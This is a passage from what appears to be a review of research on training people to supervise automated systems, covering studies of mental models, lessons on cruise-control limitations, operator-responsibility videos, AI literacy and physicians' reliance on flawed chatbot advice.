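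Testing more than once can show whether experience makes up for brief training. In *Automated Lane Keep assist System*, Shivankar (2021) gave one group of drivers a short introduction and another group a detailed introduction to a system that steers and controls speed in slow motorway traffic. The detailed introduction included videos of how the system would react in different situations. Shivankar tested the drivers' knowledge after the training and again as they completed three drives in a simulator. The group with detailed training scored 5.5% higher at first and 6.5% higher after the last drive, so driving with the system did not close the gap. The groups' trust in the system did not measurably differ, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in knowledge.

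Chatbots and some other systems can answer the same question differently each time, so the trainer has to run each case several times and ask operators to predict how often the system will get it right.

Verí found no validated test of whether people can set the permissions of an AI agent that acts on their behalf, recover from its errors and check its work independently. Trainers therefore have to write their own exercises. For example, a trainer could show programmers a coding agent's settings and a project that contains a file of passwords, ask which files the agent can read, and then run the agent to see who was right.

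## Teaching operators how the system works

People have strong but conflicting intuitions about whether knowing how a device works makes someone better at using it. Such knowledge seems certain to help, but it also seems to make no difference, since almost anyone can phone another country without knowing how the telephone network connects the call. The psychologists David Kieras and Susan Bovair pointed out this conflict in 1983 and ran some of the first experiments to settle it.

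### Learning a control panel

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to operate a small panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Their aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a few pages of text about what was inside the panel, and had to pass a quiz on them.

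In the text's story, taken from the television series *Star Trek*, the panel fired a weapon called a phaser. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator could feed the phaser, and each accumulator had its own firing button. A light on the panel meant a particular component was working and receiving power.

Both groups then received identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests the same day and another about a week later.

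| | Learned by rote | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Errors per procedure while learning | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Correct responses, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses, a week later | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Shortcuts used a week later, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

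The shortcuts existed because Kieras and Bovair had put needless steps into some of the procedures. For example, when the booster failed, its light stayed off and the phaser could not fire, but the procedure required people to select an accumulator and press the firing button before reporting the fault. Someone who knew what the light meant could report the fault immediately.

However, the lesson on the mechanism took about 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so the group that received it spent longer learning overall. At the average saving of 76 seconds per procedure, trainees would need to learn 15 procedures to recover the time spent on the lesson. The saving was large for the first procedure and for two in which an accumulator failed, and small or absent for the rest.

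Knowing the mechanism also made one kind of mistake more common. People sometimes decided that the phaser could not fire and gave up without pressing the first button, although it would have worked. By the proportions Kieras and Bovair report, this happened about 49 times in the group that knew the mechanism and 15 times in the group that did not.

People also overlooked a conclusion that the diagram supported. If the main accumulator's light was on but the phaser did not fire, the phaser itself had to be broken, so trying the other accumulator could not help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, the group that knew the mechanism got only 11% of its responses to this fault right, and the other group got 21% right.

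To find out why the lesson helped, Kieras and Bovair asked ten more people to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that needed at least seven. Four of the other five began with a procedure that needed only five actions and took an average of 26 to find it. They worked across the panel from left to right or tried every combination. Some suspected that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them.

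By their third run through the malfunctions, however, the people without the diagram needed about eight actions per fault, as few as the others had needed on their second run. They had learned by trial and error what the diagram would have shown them. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn a device when a wrong guess does no harm, but a pilot or plant operator can rarely use it safely outside a simulator.

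### Which facts helped

The *Star Trek* lesson told an entertaining story, explained why components such as the booster were necessary, and described which control and light belonged to each component. Any of these might have made the difference. Kieras (1984) separated their effects in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* by giving 30 people different versions of the lesson and asking them to work out how to operate the panel.

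One version kept the connections but removed the story and the reasons, so the phaser became a "pulser" and the accumulators became "activators". Another kept the story and added invented physics, such as how the ship stored energy in "energon rings", but did not mention the controls or lights. This second version was about as long as the other lessons and had its own diagram and quiz. The table shows the average number of actions people tried for each fault or normal case.

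| | No story | *Star Trek* story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Connections between controls, components and lights | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections made a large difference. The story seemed to help people who did not know the connections, but this could be due to chance. Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from the connections and some general rules about how power flows.

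Kieras and Bovair concluded that structural knowledge helps people learn procedures when they can use it to infer what to do. The knowledge can be shallow. People needed to know only that power had to pass through a booster and that its light showed whether it did, not how the booster worked. Structural knowledge is useless when there is nothing to infer because the procedure is simple or already well practised, which is why telephone users do without it. It is most useful when a device is new, has broken down or has to do something unusual, or when the operator has forgotten the procedure. Kieras and Bovair also warned that a mechanism can be too complicated to be worth learning, and that people who misremember it may do worse than people who never learned it.

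The panel was an easy case because its diagram was complete and it moved in separate steps that waited for the operator. The participants also never had to judge whether the machine had made a good decision, which is the main task in supervising an automated system.

### Theory and process control

In a chemical plant, a valve adjustment may take minutes to have its full effect, and other conditions change in the meantime. In a study from the 1960s, Crossman and Cooke had people control the temperature of water that responded slowly to heating. Teaching them the theory of the process did not improve their control.

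Morris and Rouse reached a similar result in 1985 with a computer simulation of a plant in which fluid moved through a network of tanks. Some participants learned procedures for running the plant, some learned the principles that governed its behaviour, and some learned both. Participants who learned the procedures ran the plant more steadily, but learning the principles did not improve control.

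Kieras's distinction explains part of this. Someone who knows the law by which water heats up can't readily use it to decide how far to turn the control now. The physics of energon rings had the same limitation. But unlike that invented physics, the principles in the 1985 study were relevant, because they concerned the plant that people were running. A more likely obstacle is that the operator has to apply the principle to several changing quantities at once. Bainbridge's experienced operators had acquired their smooth control through practice.

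### Correcting a recommender and trusting an aid

Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2012), in *Tell me more?*, taught some users of a music recommender how it chose songs. Users could steer the recommender with feedback, so knowing what information it used could help them decide what to tell it. Those taught quickly formed sound mental models, and those whose models improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. Rismani and colleagues cite research from the same group as a reason to expect structural knowledge to help writers control an AI assistant too.

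This result fits Kieras's account, since users could infer useful actions from the mechanism. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to improve their mental models, and users who cared more about the recommender may have both learned more about it and tried harder to adjust it. Satisfaction is also an easier standard to meet than most operators face, because a recommender succeeds if the listener likes the songs, while a doctor can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

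In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

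The effect of telling operators why a system fails depends on whether the reason helps them recognise the failures. Suppose people learn that an aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person. If they can see the shadow, they can check the aid's advice on that image. If they cannot, the explanation only makes past mistakes seem excusable, and they will rely on the aid more in every case. That is an improvement if they had been ignoring a good aid, but dangerous if the aid is poor.

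Greater reliance can improve results even if people are no better at spotting errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulator. Telling them beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow it more and perform better.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

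In their cover-letter experiment, Rismani and colleagues tested more directly whether structural knowledge improves oversight. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing tools and had about 20 minutes to write. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions for continuing the text. Participants could insert one, with or without editing it, or ignore them all. They could also type instructions in a separate box to steer later suggestions. The software planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

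The four-minute video showed how to use the assistant, and a nine-minute version also explained how it worked. The longer version described how a language model continues the text, how the software filters the model's suggestions before displaying them, and how changing the opening sentence or instruction affects the results. It did not cover where the assistant was likely to fail.

| | Video on use | Video on use and mechanism |
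|---|---|---|
| Right answers to three questions about the mechanism | 40% | 79% |
| Suggestions accepted per 100 requests | 65 | 69 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 15% | 23% |
| Suggestions with errors accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rated ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The second group's finished letters had more errors per word than the first group's, by 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67), according to the grammar checker Grammarly. If the scores are normally distributed, a random letter from the second group would have more errors per word than one from the first about 68% of the time. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no measurable difference.

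Both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes and avoided many of them. If someone had picked suggestions at random, about 40% of those accepted would have contained mistakes. The group that learned the mechanism did better than that, but apparently not as well as the other group.

The researchers suspected that the longer video made people too trusting, but their evidence is indirect because their survey had no question about trust in general. People who learned the mechanism found the assistant easier to use, although this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several ratings at once. But both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5, so even the group with the higher average could hardly have believed that it did not need to check them.

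The acceptance figures also fit poorly with a general increase in reliance. Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough totals per 100 requests. The first group accepted about 56 sound suggestions and 10 with errors, and the second about 53 and 16. The second group seems to have been worse at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, but about as ready to accept suggestions overall. Rismani and colleagues mention another possible reason, that this group paid more attention to the content of suggestions than to their grammar.

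It is also possible that the lesson had no such effect. Several features of the study leave room for doubt:

- Ten of the 24 people who learned the mechanism were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 in the other group. People wrote about 60% of their letters themselves, so some of the extra errors may have been their own. An analysis that allowed for native language found a weaker difference in the number of flawed suggestions accepted per word (*p* = 0.07, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Rismani and colleagues do not report the same analysis for the finished letters.
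- The tests of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The difference in the share of accepted suggestions that contained errors was not significant even without a correction.
- The small pilot study pointed the other way. That could easily have been chance, but the researchers used its result to decide how many people the main study needed.
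- The assistant used GPT-3.5, a much older model than those now in common use. Current models seldom misspell a word, and their mistakes are more often fluent statements that happen to be false.

The software planted the errors by prompting the language model to rewrite some of its suggestions with a deliberate mistake, so they did not come from the mechanism in the video. A person who understood language models well would expect their text to be grammatical, since the models are trained on mostly grammatical writing. Accurate knowledge of the mechanism therefore did not help people find these errors, and may even have given them a reason not to look.

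### Drivers who knew the cruise control's limits

Rismani and colleagues had expected structural knowledge to help, partly because *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) seemed to show that it did for adaptive cruise control. The evidence in that study is less clear than the citation implies.

Gaspar and colleagues screened 231 people with a four-question quiz about adaptive cruise control. Those who got three or four answers right could join a "strong" group, and those who got none or one right could join a "weak" group. The researchers excluded anyone who got two right. Seventy-eight people took part in the study, 39 in each group.

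The weak group then read short lists on how to turn the system on and off and adjust the speed. The strong group also studied diagrams and detailed descriptions of what the system did and where it would fail. During a practice drive, a researcher gave the strong group fuller answers to questions, for example that the radar picks up only what is directly in front of it. On a test afterwards, the strong group got 93% right and the weak group 66%. The gap was widest on questions about the system's limitations, which the strong group got 92% right and the weak group 47%.

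Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator built around a full-size Toyota Camry. In three events, the cruise control did not respond to an obstacle ahead: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car that drifted towards the edge of the lane. Vehicles in the next lane made it hard to swerve immediately.

Among drivers who switched the system off, those in the strong group tended to do so sooner, although the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). They also stayed further from the obstacle (*p* = 0.04). Almost everyone switched the system off for the roadworks, which suggests that drivers need no special knowledge when the danger is obvious. The strong group was more likely than the weak group to switch it off for the motorcycle, but not for the drifting car. Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and one in the strong group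 hit the drifting car. There were too few crashes to show a difference between the groups.

In another event, the driver came up behind a slow vehicle and the cruise control did begin to brake. Sixteen drivers in the weak group left the system on, compared with nine in the strong group. Switching it off was a reasonable precaution because the car was closing in fast. But if the strong group was more willing to take over even when the system was working, that may partly explain why it reacted faster in other events. The researchers would have needed many more events in which the system worked to distinguish this willingness from better recognition of failures.

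The study's greatest weakness is that it did not assign drivers to groups at random. Eighteen drivers in the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group. The strong group may have reacted sooner because of that experience, or because people interested in car technology drive differently. Gaspar and colleagues also found that drivers with higher test scores switched the system off sooner in the three events where it did not respond (correlations of −0.31 to −0.36). But these correlations combine both groups, so the same difference in experience may also affect them.

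The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which helped fund the study, concluded in a summary that the quality of a driver's mental model "clearly impacted driving safety and performance". It added that a modest amount of information had produced large differences between the groups. But the groups already differed before they received that information, so the experiment cannot show how much effect the lesson had.

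Another result makes it less likely that knowledge made the drivers complacent. *Advanced vehicle technology* describes a simulator study with 78 drivers, apparently the same ones. Drivers with more accurate mental models of the system looked at the road ahead more often in the early part of normal driving. If they had trusted the system too much, we would expect them to look less often.

### When knowing the mechanism helps

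The cruise-control lesson gave drivers information they could use to predict some of the system's errors, whereas the writing lesson did not. This difference may matter more than the difference in task. A driver who knows that the radar detects only what is directly ahead can work out that it may lose a car at the edge of the lane, but knowing that the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them does not help a writer tell which one contains a misspelt word.

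The studies of the control panel, the recommender and the cruise control suggest that knowing how a system works helps people when they can use that knowledge to work out an action they need or to foresee a failure. When they can't, they may still feel after the lesson that they understand the system. Dzindolet's studies give the best evidence that an explanation can do harm in such cases, because they measured trust as well as reliance. The writing study is weaker evidence because its participants knew that the suggestions contained mistakes.

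No study has fairly tested this account. Kieras compared useful and useless facts about a mechanism, but his participants were learning to operate a device and did not have to judge its advice. The studies of reliance each used one lesson, and the explanation for their different results came only after the results were known. The process-control results fit the account only in part, because participants had relevant principles but could not apply them.

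An experiment on the cruise control could settle much of this by assigning drivers at random to four lessons of equal length. Every lesson would cover the controls, and the rest of the time would go to one of the following:

1. more practice with the controls
2. the physics of radar
3. the parts of the mechanism that cause failures, such as the software discarding echoes from still objects
4. a plain list of the failures, with no reasons

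Drivers would then face many events, some of which the system could handle. If the account is right, drivers who learned about the discarded echoes should tell failures from normal operation better than those who learned radar physics. The physics lesson might only change how readily drivers step in. Comparing the third lesson with the fourth would show whether teaching the mechanism adds anything to teaching the limits alone, for instance by helping drivers foresee a failure not on the list.

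Until someone runs such an experiment, trainers could teach only the structural facts that help operators predict what the system will do. For example, a driver who knows how the software treats stationary objects can predict that the car may speed up when a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals stopped traffic. The course could leave out how radar measures speed, since that doesn't help the driver predict this.

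## Teaching limits, duties and general knowledge of AI

A course can list the situations in which a system may fail without explaining how the system works. It can tell operators what they are still responsible for while the system is running. Or it can teach people about AI in general, in the hope that they will apply the lessons to whatever system they use. Researchers have tried all three approaches and found it easier to improve people's knowledge than their behavior.

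### Lists of limitations

Car manuals already list many limitations, and there is some reason to expect these lists to help. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) cites a simulator study in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they encountered one.

A test-track study by Victor and colleagues, which DeGuzman also describes, is less encouraging. The researchers taught drivers the limitations of a car that controlled its own speed and steering, and reminded them during the drive to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. Still, 30% hit a stationary inflatable car. From interviews afterwards, the researchers concluded that many of those who crashed had trusted or expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

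*Effects of Training Content and Approach* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a study for the AAA Foundation, compared several ways of teaching drivers the limitations of driver-assistance systems. It included two experiments with 60 drivers each. The courses covered adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance (which steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane) and partial automation (which combines cruise control with continuous steering). Every course taught conditions that limit these systems, such as fog, sharp curves and faded lane markings.

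In the first experiment, 20 drivers watched a basic video. Another 20 watched a version that also warned them against trusting the systems too much and losing track of the traffic. The remaining 20 watched the basic video after seeing the correct answers to a preliminary test and discussing their mistakes with a researcher. Averaged across the three systems, test scores rose from 71% to 82% with the basic video, from 73% to 84% with the added warnings and from 68% to 88% with feedback.

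Zhang and colleagues recommend feedback because of this result. But the final test repeated the questions from the preliminary one, so the feedback group had already seen the answers. Some of its extra gain may come from remembering those answers rather than from understanding the systems better.

All the drivers then used the systems in a simulator, with instructions to switch each one off when it reached a limitation. The three groups made the right decision in 68% to 72% of cases, and neither their decisions nor their reaction times measurably differed, even though the feedback group had higher test scores.

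The second experiment compared videos with lessons in a real car on a one-mile test track. Some drivers only watched, either a video or a researcher driving. Others answered questions during the video or drove the car themselves. Each group had 15 drivers. The table gives each group's average test score over the three systems and its share of correct decisions in nine simulator scenarios.

| Training | Score before | Score after | Right decisions |
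|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a video | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Answered questions during a video | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| Rode in the car | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| Drove the car | 74% | 89% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues found that lessons in the car improved knowledge more than videos did, after adjusting for differences such as the drivers' earlier scores. Without the adjustment, both groups gained about 14 points, and the drivers taught in the car had higher final scores mainly because they already knew more at the start. Answering questions during the video helped people learn about partial automation, but people who drove the car learned no more than those who rode in it.

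The drivers who rode in the car finished with the best knowledge but made the fewest right decisions. The differences in decisions could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra knowledge helped. Drivers who had practised in the car took about 10 seconds to switch off the cruise control when it reached its limits, compared with about 6 seconds for those who had ridden as passengers.

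Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lessons in the car, which included a sharp curve and roadworks, prepared drivers better for similar situations. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from one scenario, a sharp curve with partial automation, where 29 of the 30 drivers taught in the car made the right decision, compared with 23 of the 30 taught by video. The groups differed by only one driver on a sharp curve with cruise control (18 taught in the car and 19 taught by video) and at roadworks (18 and 17).

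In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that any one type of training led to significantly better decisions to switch the systems off than the others. Neither experiment included untrained drivers, so all the courses may have improved decisions by about the same amount.

The researchers also counted a decision as right if it matched what drivers had learned about the system's limitations. In the first experiment, they had programmed the systems to work properly even in fog or a dark tunnel, so a driver who left lane-keeping on in the fog lost a point even though the car stayed in its lane. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because nothing seemed to be going wrong. Leaving it on was risky by the manual's standard, but it is a different mistake from ignoring a visible failure.

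Experience may also weaken the link between knowing a system's limitations and trusting it less. DeGuzman surveyed 364 drivers in the United States and Canada. Among people who had never used cruise control or lane-keeping of this kind, those who were better at telling what the systems could and could not do trusted them less. Among owners, there was no measurable relationship, though the survey included only 102 of them. Owners may base their trust on how their car has behaved.

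### The operator's duty

A different kind of course tells drivers they must watch the road at all times, whatever the system can do. DeGuzman and the engineer Birsen Donmez compared two eight-minute videos about the same Toyota systems, one taking this approach and the other listing the systems' limitations.

The limitation video covered 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 in which lane-keeping might not. The responsibility video showed only two, a car cutting in ahead and lane markings that disappeared. It played each scene twice, once with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, and once with the driver watching the road and taking over in time.

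In an online study by DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), 62 people watched one of the videos. Before the video, after it, and at least four weeks later, they saw 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if they were using both systems. Half the clips showed a situation that the driver would need to handle.

Neither video was measurably better at teaching people to tell these situations from the others. People who had never used the systems improved with either video and kept the improvement at the later session. Experienced users did not measurably improve with either.

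The limitation video made people readier to take over, whether or not they needed to. In signal detection terms, it lowered their criterion without making their sensitivity better than the other group's. This difference had disappeared by the later session. People who saw the limitation video also trusted the systems less in clips of situations the systems could handle.

Some participants found the list discouraging. Of the newcomers who saw it, 44% became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant. One participant said there were "just too many negative possibilities". Two said they would not use the systems at all.

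A list of limitations can also have the opposite effect. Two newcomers said that knowing where the systems failed would make them more comfortable doing something else while driving in situations where the systems should work. One compared this knowledge to a green light. Their inference would be reasonable if the list were complete, but no list of a car's limitations is complete.

The online study recorded only what people said they would do. DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulator. Thirteen saw a limitation video, 13 saw a responsibility video and 14 saw neither. Every driver had a system that tracked their eyes, showed a warning after they looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. Drivers could also do a distracting task on a screen beside the wheel, scrolling through phrases to find a match.

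Each driver faced eight events in which the car had to slow down, and in half of them the cruise control could not brake hard enough. Clues appeared before each event, such as a car closing on a slow lorry in the next lane, which suggested that the car might pull out.

Before these clues appeared, drivers who had seen the responsibility video made 75% fewer long glances (at least three seconds) at the distracting task than untrained drivers, and 65% fewer than those who had seen the limitation video. Once the clues were visible, the responsibility group spent more of their time looking at them than the limitation group did. When drivers in the responsibility group took over, they did so earlier than those in either of the other groups.

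Behavior differed between the three groups, but their knowledge of the systems' limitations and their trust did not measurably differ. The drivers in Zhang's study, by contrast, had learned more but did not make better decisions.

The result needs to be replicated. The study had so few drivers that the true reduction in long glances compared with no training could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. DeGuzman also tested many measures of attention, and most showed no effect of training before the clues appeared. The smallest gap to the car in front, the measure closest to safety, did not differ between the groups.

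The earlier takeovers also did not measurably depend on whether the cruise control needed help. The responsibility video seems to have made drivers more watchful, but there is no sign that it made them better judges of the system. That may be good enough in a car, where watching the road takes little effort and taking over too early usually does no harm.

The warnings in Zhang's first experiment made some of the same points as DeGuzman's video. Drivers who heard them kept a steadier position in their lane but did not make better decisions about switching off the cruise control. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues added the warnings to a full list of limitations, while DeGuzman's video replaced most of the list. The two studies also measured different things, which may explain the difference. A reminder to pay attention should affect where drivers look more than whether they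 remember that a tunnel is a reason to switch off the cruise control.

There may still be a case for teaching drivers both a system's limitations and their own role. DeGuzman cites a simulator study by Zheng and colleagues in which drivers used cruise control more when a course on its limitations also explained their role. Drivers may find the limitations less off-putting if they know what to do about them.

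The rest of a course can also undermine its lessons on limitations. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), another AAA Foundation study, Singer and Jenness taught 90 people about the same car. Some learned to use "AutonoDrive" from material that described its abilities optimistically, while others learned to use "DriveAssist" from more realistic material.

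Both sets of material described the system's limitations, but DeGuzman reports that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the car to handle situations that it could not, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. The two sets differed in both name and tone, so the study cannot show how much the name alone contributed. Trainers should still check that a product's name and advertising do not contradict the course.

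Voluntary training also depends on people choosing to use it. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of training drivers would choose. The researchers asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and told them the car was a prototype. Every driver had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these materials.

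Drivers were more likely to use the interactive lessons than the video or the flip-book, and more than 80% of those offered the lessons completed most or all of them. Greatbatch and colleagues had chosen a route with light traffic and placed the lessons where they judged it safe to listen, which would be harder to arrange on ordinary journeys. The finding helps trainers choose a format but not the content, because the researchers did not test whether the lessons improved anyone's driving.

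### General knowledge of AI

A hospital or office may use a dozen AI systems and replace them every few months. A separate course for each would be expensive, so teaching general AI literacy is an attractive alternative. This includes teaching what these systems can do, how to give them instructions and why their answers need checking.

The most direct evidence on whether this protects people from bad advice comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

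Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the drop on the affected cases was about twice as large.

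This shows that physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial did not test whether the training helped, because every participant had received it and the researchers randomized only the quality of the advice.

The trial does not show whether the training reduced how much faulty advice lowered physicians' scores. If untrained physicians would score 80% with sound advice and 60% with the planted errors, the training cut the loss from 20 points to about 12. If they would fall only from 80% to 75%, the training made the loss larger. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give half of each group faulty advice. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a different remedy, warning cues shown alongside the advice.

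Two larger projects studied how people with different amounts of AI knowledge behave. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence.

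If the pattern is causal, a short introductory course could take people from relying on AI too little to relying on it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned only the advice, so people who have studied or used AI may also differ from others in education, occupation or enthusiasm for technology, any of which could affect how they treat advice.

By contrast, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used data from several countries and six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their willingness was not explained by a belief that AI was more capable or more ethical. The link between knowing less about AI and being willing to use it was weaker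 for tasks that did not seem to require human qualities.

On this evidence, AI literacy might make people less eager to use AI, while Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with a little of it tend to follow AI advice too readily. The findings are compatible because wanting to use AI is different from accepting its output. A person may be keen to have a chatbot write a poem and still ignore its opinion about an aircraft. Someone else may find AI unexciting, use it only because their employer requires it, and accept whatever it produces.

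Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of whether a course has worked. A course that makes AI seem less magical could reduce misuse, but it could also discourage people from using systems that would help them.

### Why people who know the limitations still miss them

Drivers who recognise a limitation in a quiz may still fail to recall it on the road, where they have only seconds to act. In Zhang's second experiment, 12 of the 28 collisions happened on a sharp curve with the cruise control on, although every training course had covered sharp curves. Some of these drivers had apparently not seen the curve coming, and others had not realised that the cruise control would not slow the car enough.

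Explaining why the limitations exist may not solve this problem. DeGuzman describes a study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which drivers who had learned how the sensors worked were no better at deciding when to take over than drivers who had not. The researchers thought people had trouble remembering and applying the information while traffic changed around them.

In normal use, operators also get little practice at recalling limitations. When DeGuzman and Donmez spoke to their participants again after four to nine weeks, 25 had used the systems since, but only three had encountered a limitation. Other research that DeGuzman cites found that drivers forget limitations they never experience.

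Drivers who remember a limitation still have to notice when it applies. In Zhang's second experiment, 90% of drivers responded correctly to heavy traffic, which is hard to overlook, but only 17% did so when the vehicle in front hid a lane marking that the lane-keeping system needed. The drivers may have known that the system relied on the markings, but they were looking at the vehicle rather than the hidden line.

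The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and had recently learned that language models make mistakes, so time pressure and poor memory are less likely to explain their errors. But knowing that some advice is wrong does not help a physician decide which advice to check, and a wrong but plausible diagnosis contains no obvious sign of error. To catch one, physicians need a habit of checking even when nothing looks wrong, such as writing down their own diagnosis before reading the model's. A course can explain why this habit matters but cannot ensure that physicians follow it when they are busy.

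The responsibility video may have changed where drivers looked because it taught one action that applied all the time, so drivers did not have to remember 41 limitations or recognise which one applied. Constant attention is reasonable to expect from an operator who is already behind the wheel, but much less realistic for someone who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs a day and needs to know which ones deserve a closer look.

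For that operator, a trainer could rewrite each important limitation as a cue and an action. "Lane-keeping may not work if it cannot detect the lane markings" would become "If you can't see both lines, steer yourself." For an AI that summarises patients' records, the rule might be "If the summary gives a dose, check it against the prescription." None of these studies tested such rules. A trainer could test them by giving one group the list of limitations and another the rules, and comparing what they do when the cue appears.

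## Building understanding through practice and failure

Operators learn about a system by using it as well as by taking courses. They develop an intuitive understanding as they see outcomes, link them to cues and adjust their expectations. How well this understanding develops depends on which cases they encounter.

### How operators learn from outcomes

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a formula called the delta rule. Let *r* be the operator's estimate of how often the system is right. After each case, the operator moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

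$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(o - r_{\text{old}})$$

The outcome *o* is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ sets how fast the operator learns. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the operator expects the system to be right 95% of the time. One more right answer raises the estimate to 95.5%, while a wrong one lowers it to 85.5%. It would then take 11 right answers in a row to bring the estimate back to 95%. A failure changes the estimate more than a success does simply because it is more surprising.

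An operator with a single estimate of a system's reliability can judge only whether to rely on it in general. To foresee particular failures, the operator needs separate estimates for different kinds of situation. A driver whose cruise control fails to respond to a parked lorry should lower the estimate for stationary vehicles and keep the estimate for moving vehicles unchanged. A driver who wrongly blames the rain will distrust the system on wet days but still rely on it when approaching the next parked lorry.

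Varied cases help operators find the right cue. If every parked lorry a driver meets is in the rain, the driver can't tell whether the lorry or the rain made the system fail. Operators also need feedback while they still remember what they saw. If someone accepts a wrong output and never learns it was wrong, they will count it as a success and trust the system more.

The hardest condition to meet is having enough failures to learn from. If a system fails once in 200 cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is 0.995ⁿ, or 78% for 50 cases and 37% for 200. If the system fails in several ways, each kind of failure is rarer still. Javaux's account of memory suggests that operators also forget the exceptions they were taught if they seldom encounter them.

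Even people who see failures may not work out what they have in common. In an experiment reported in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people watched videos of blood vessels and judged, with an AI's help, whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Afterwards, 72% were unsure or said they did not know what types of error the AI made. The researchers had tuned two of the AI's three versions to recognise one condition better than the other. Of the 33 people who used those versions and answered a question about which kind of vessel the AI got wrong more often, only nine were right, while 21 thought it made both errors equally often.

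People learn faster if someone tells them what to look for. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gave some participants short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail before they labelled 30 items with its help. On reviews and bird pictures, the descriptions improved accuracy, and people who had them kept improving as they worked. On satellite images, people who had the descriptions started well ahead of people working without the AI, but both groups finished at about the same level.

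### Meeting failures in training

Training can expose operators to failures that they do not meet in ordinary use. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied the effect of this exposure on 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and recommended what to do. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only some met wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did.

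Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the people in that experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one in the test.

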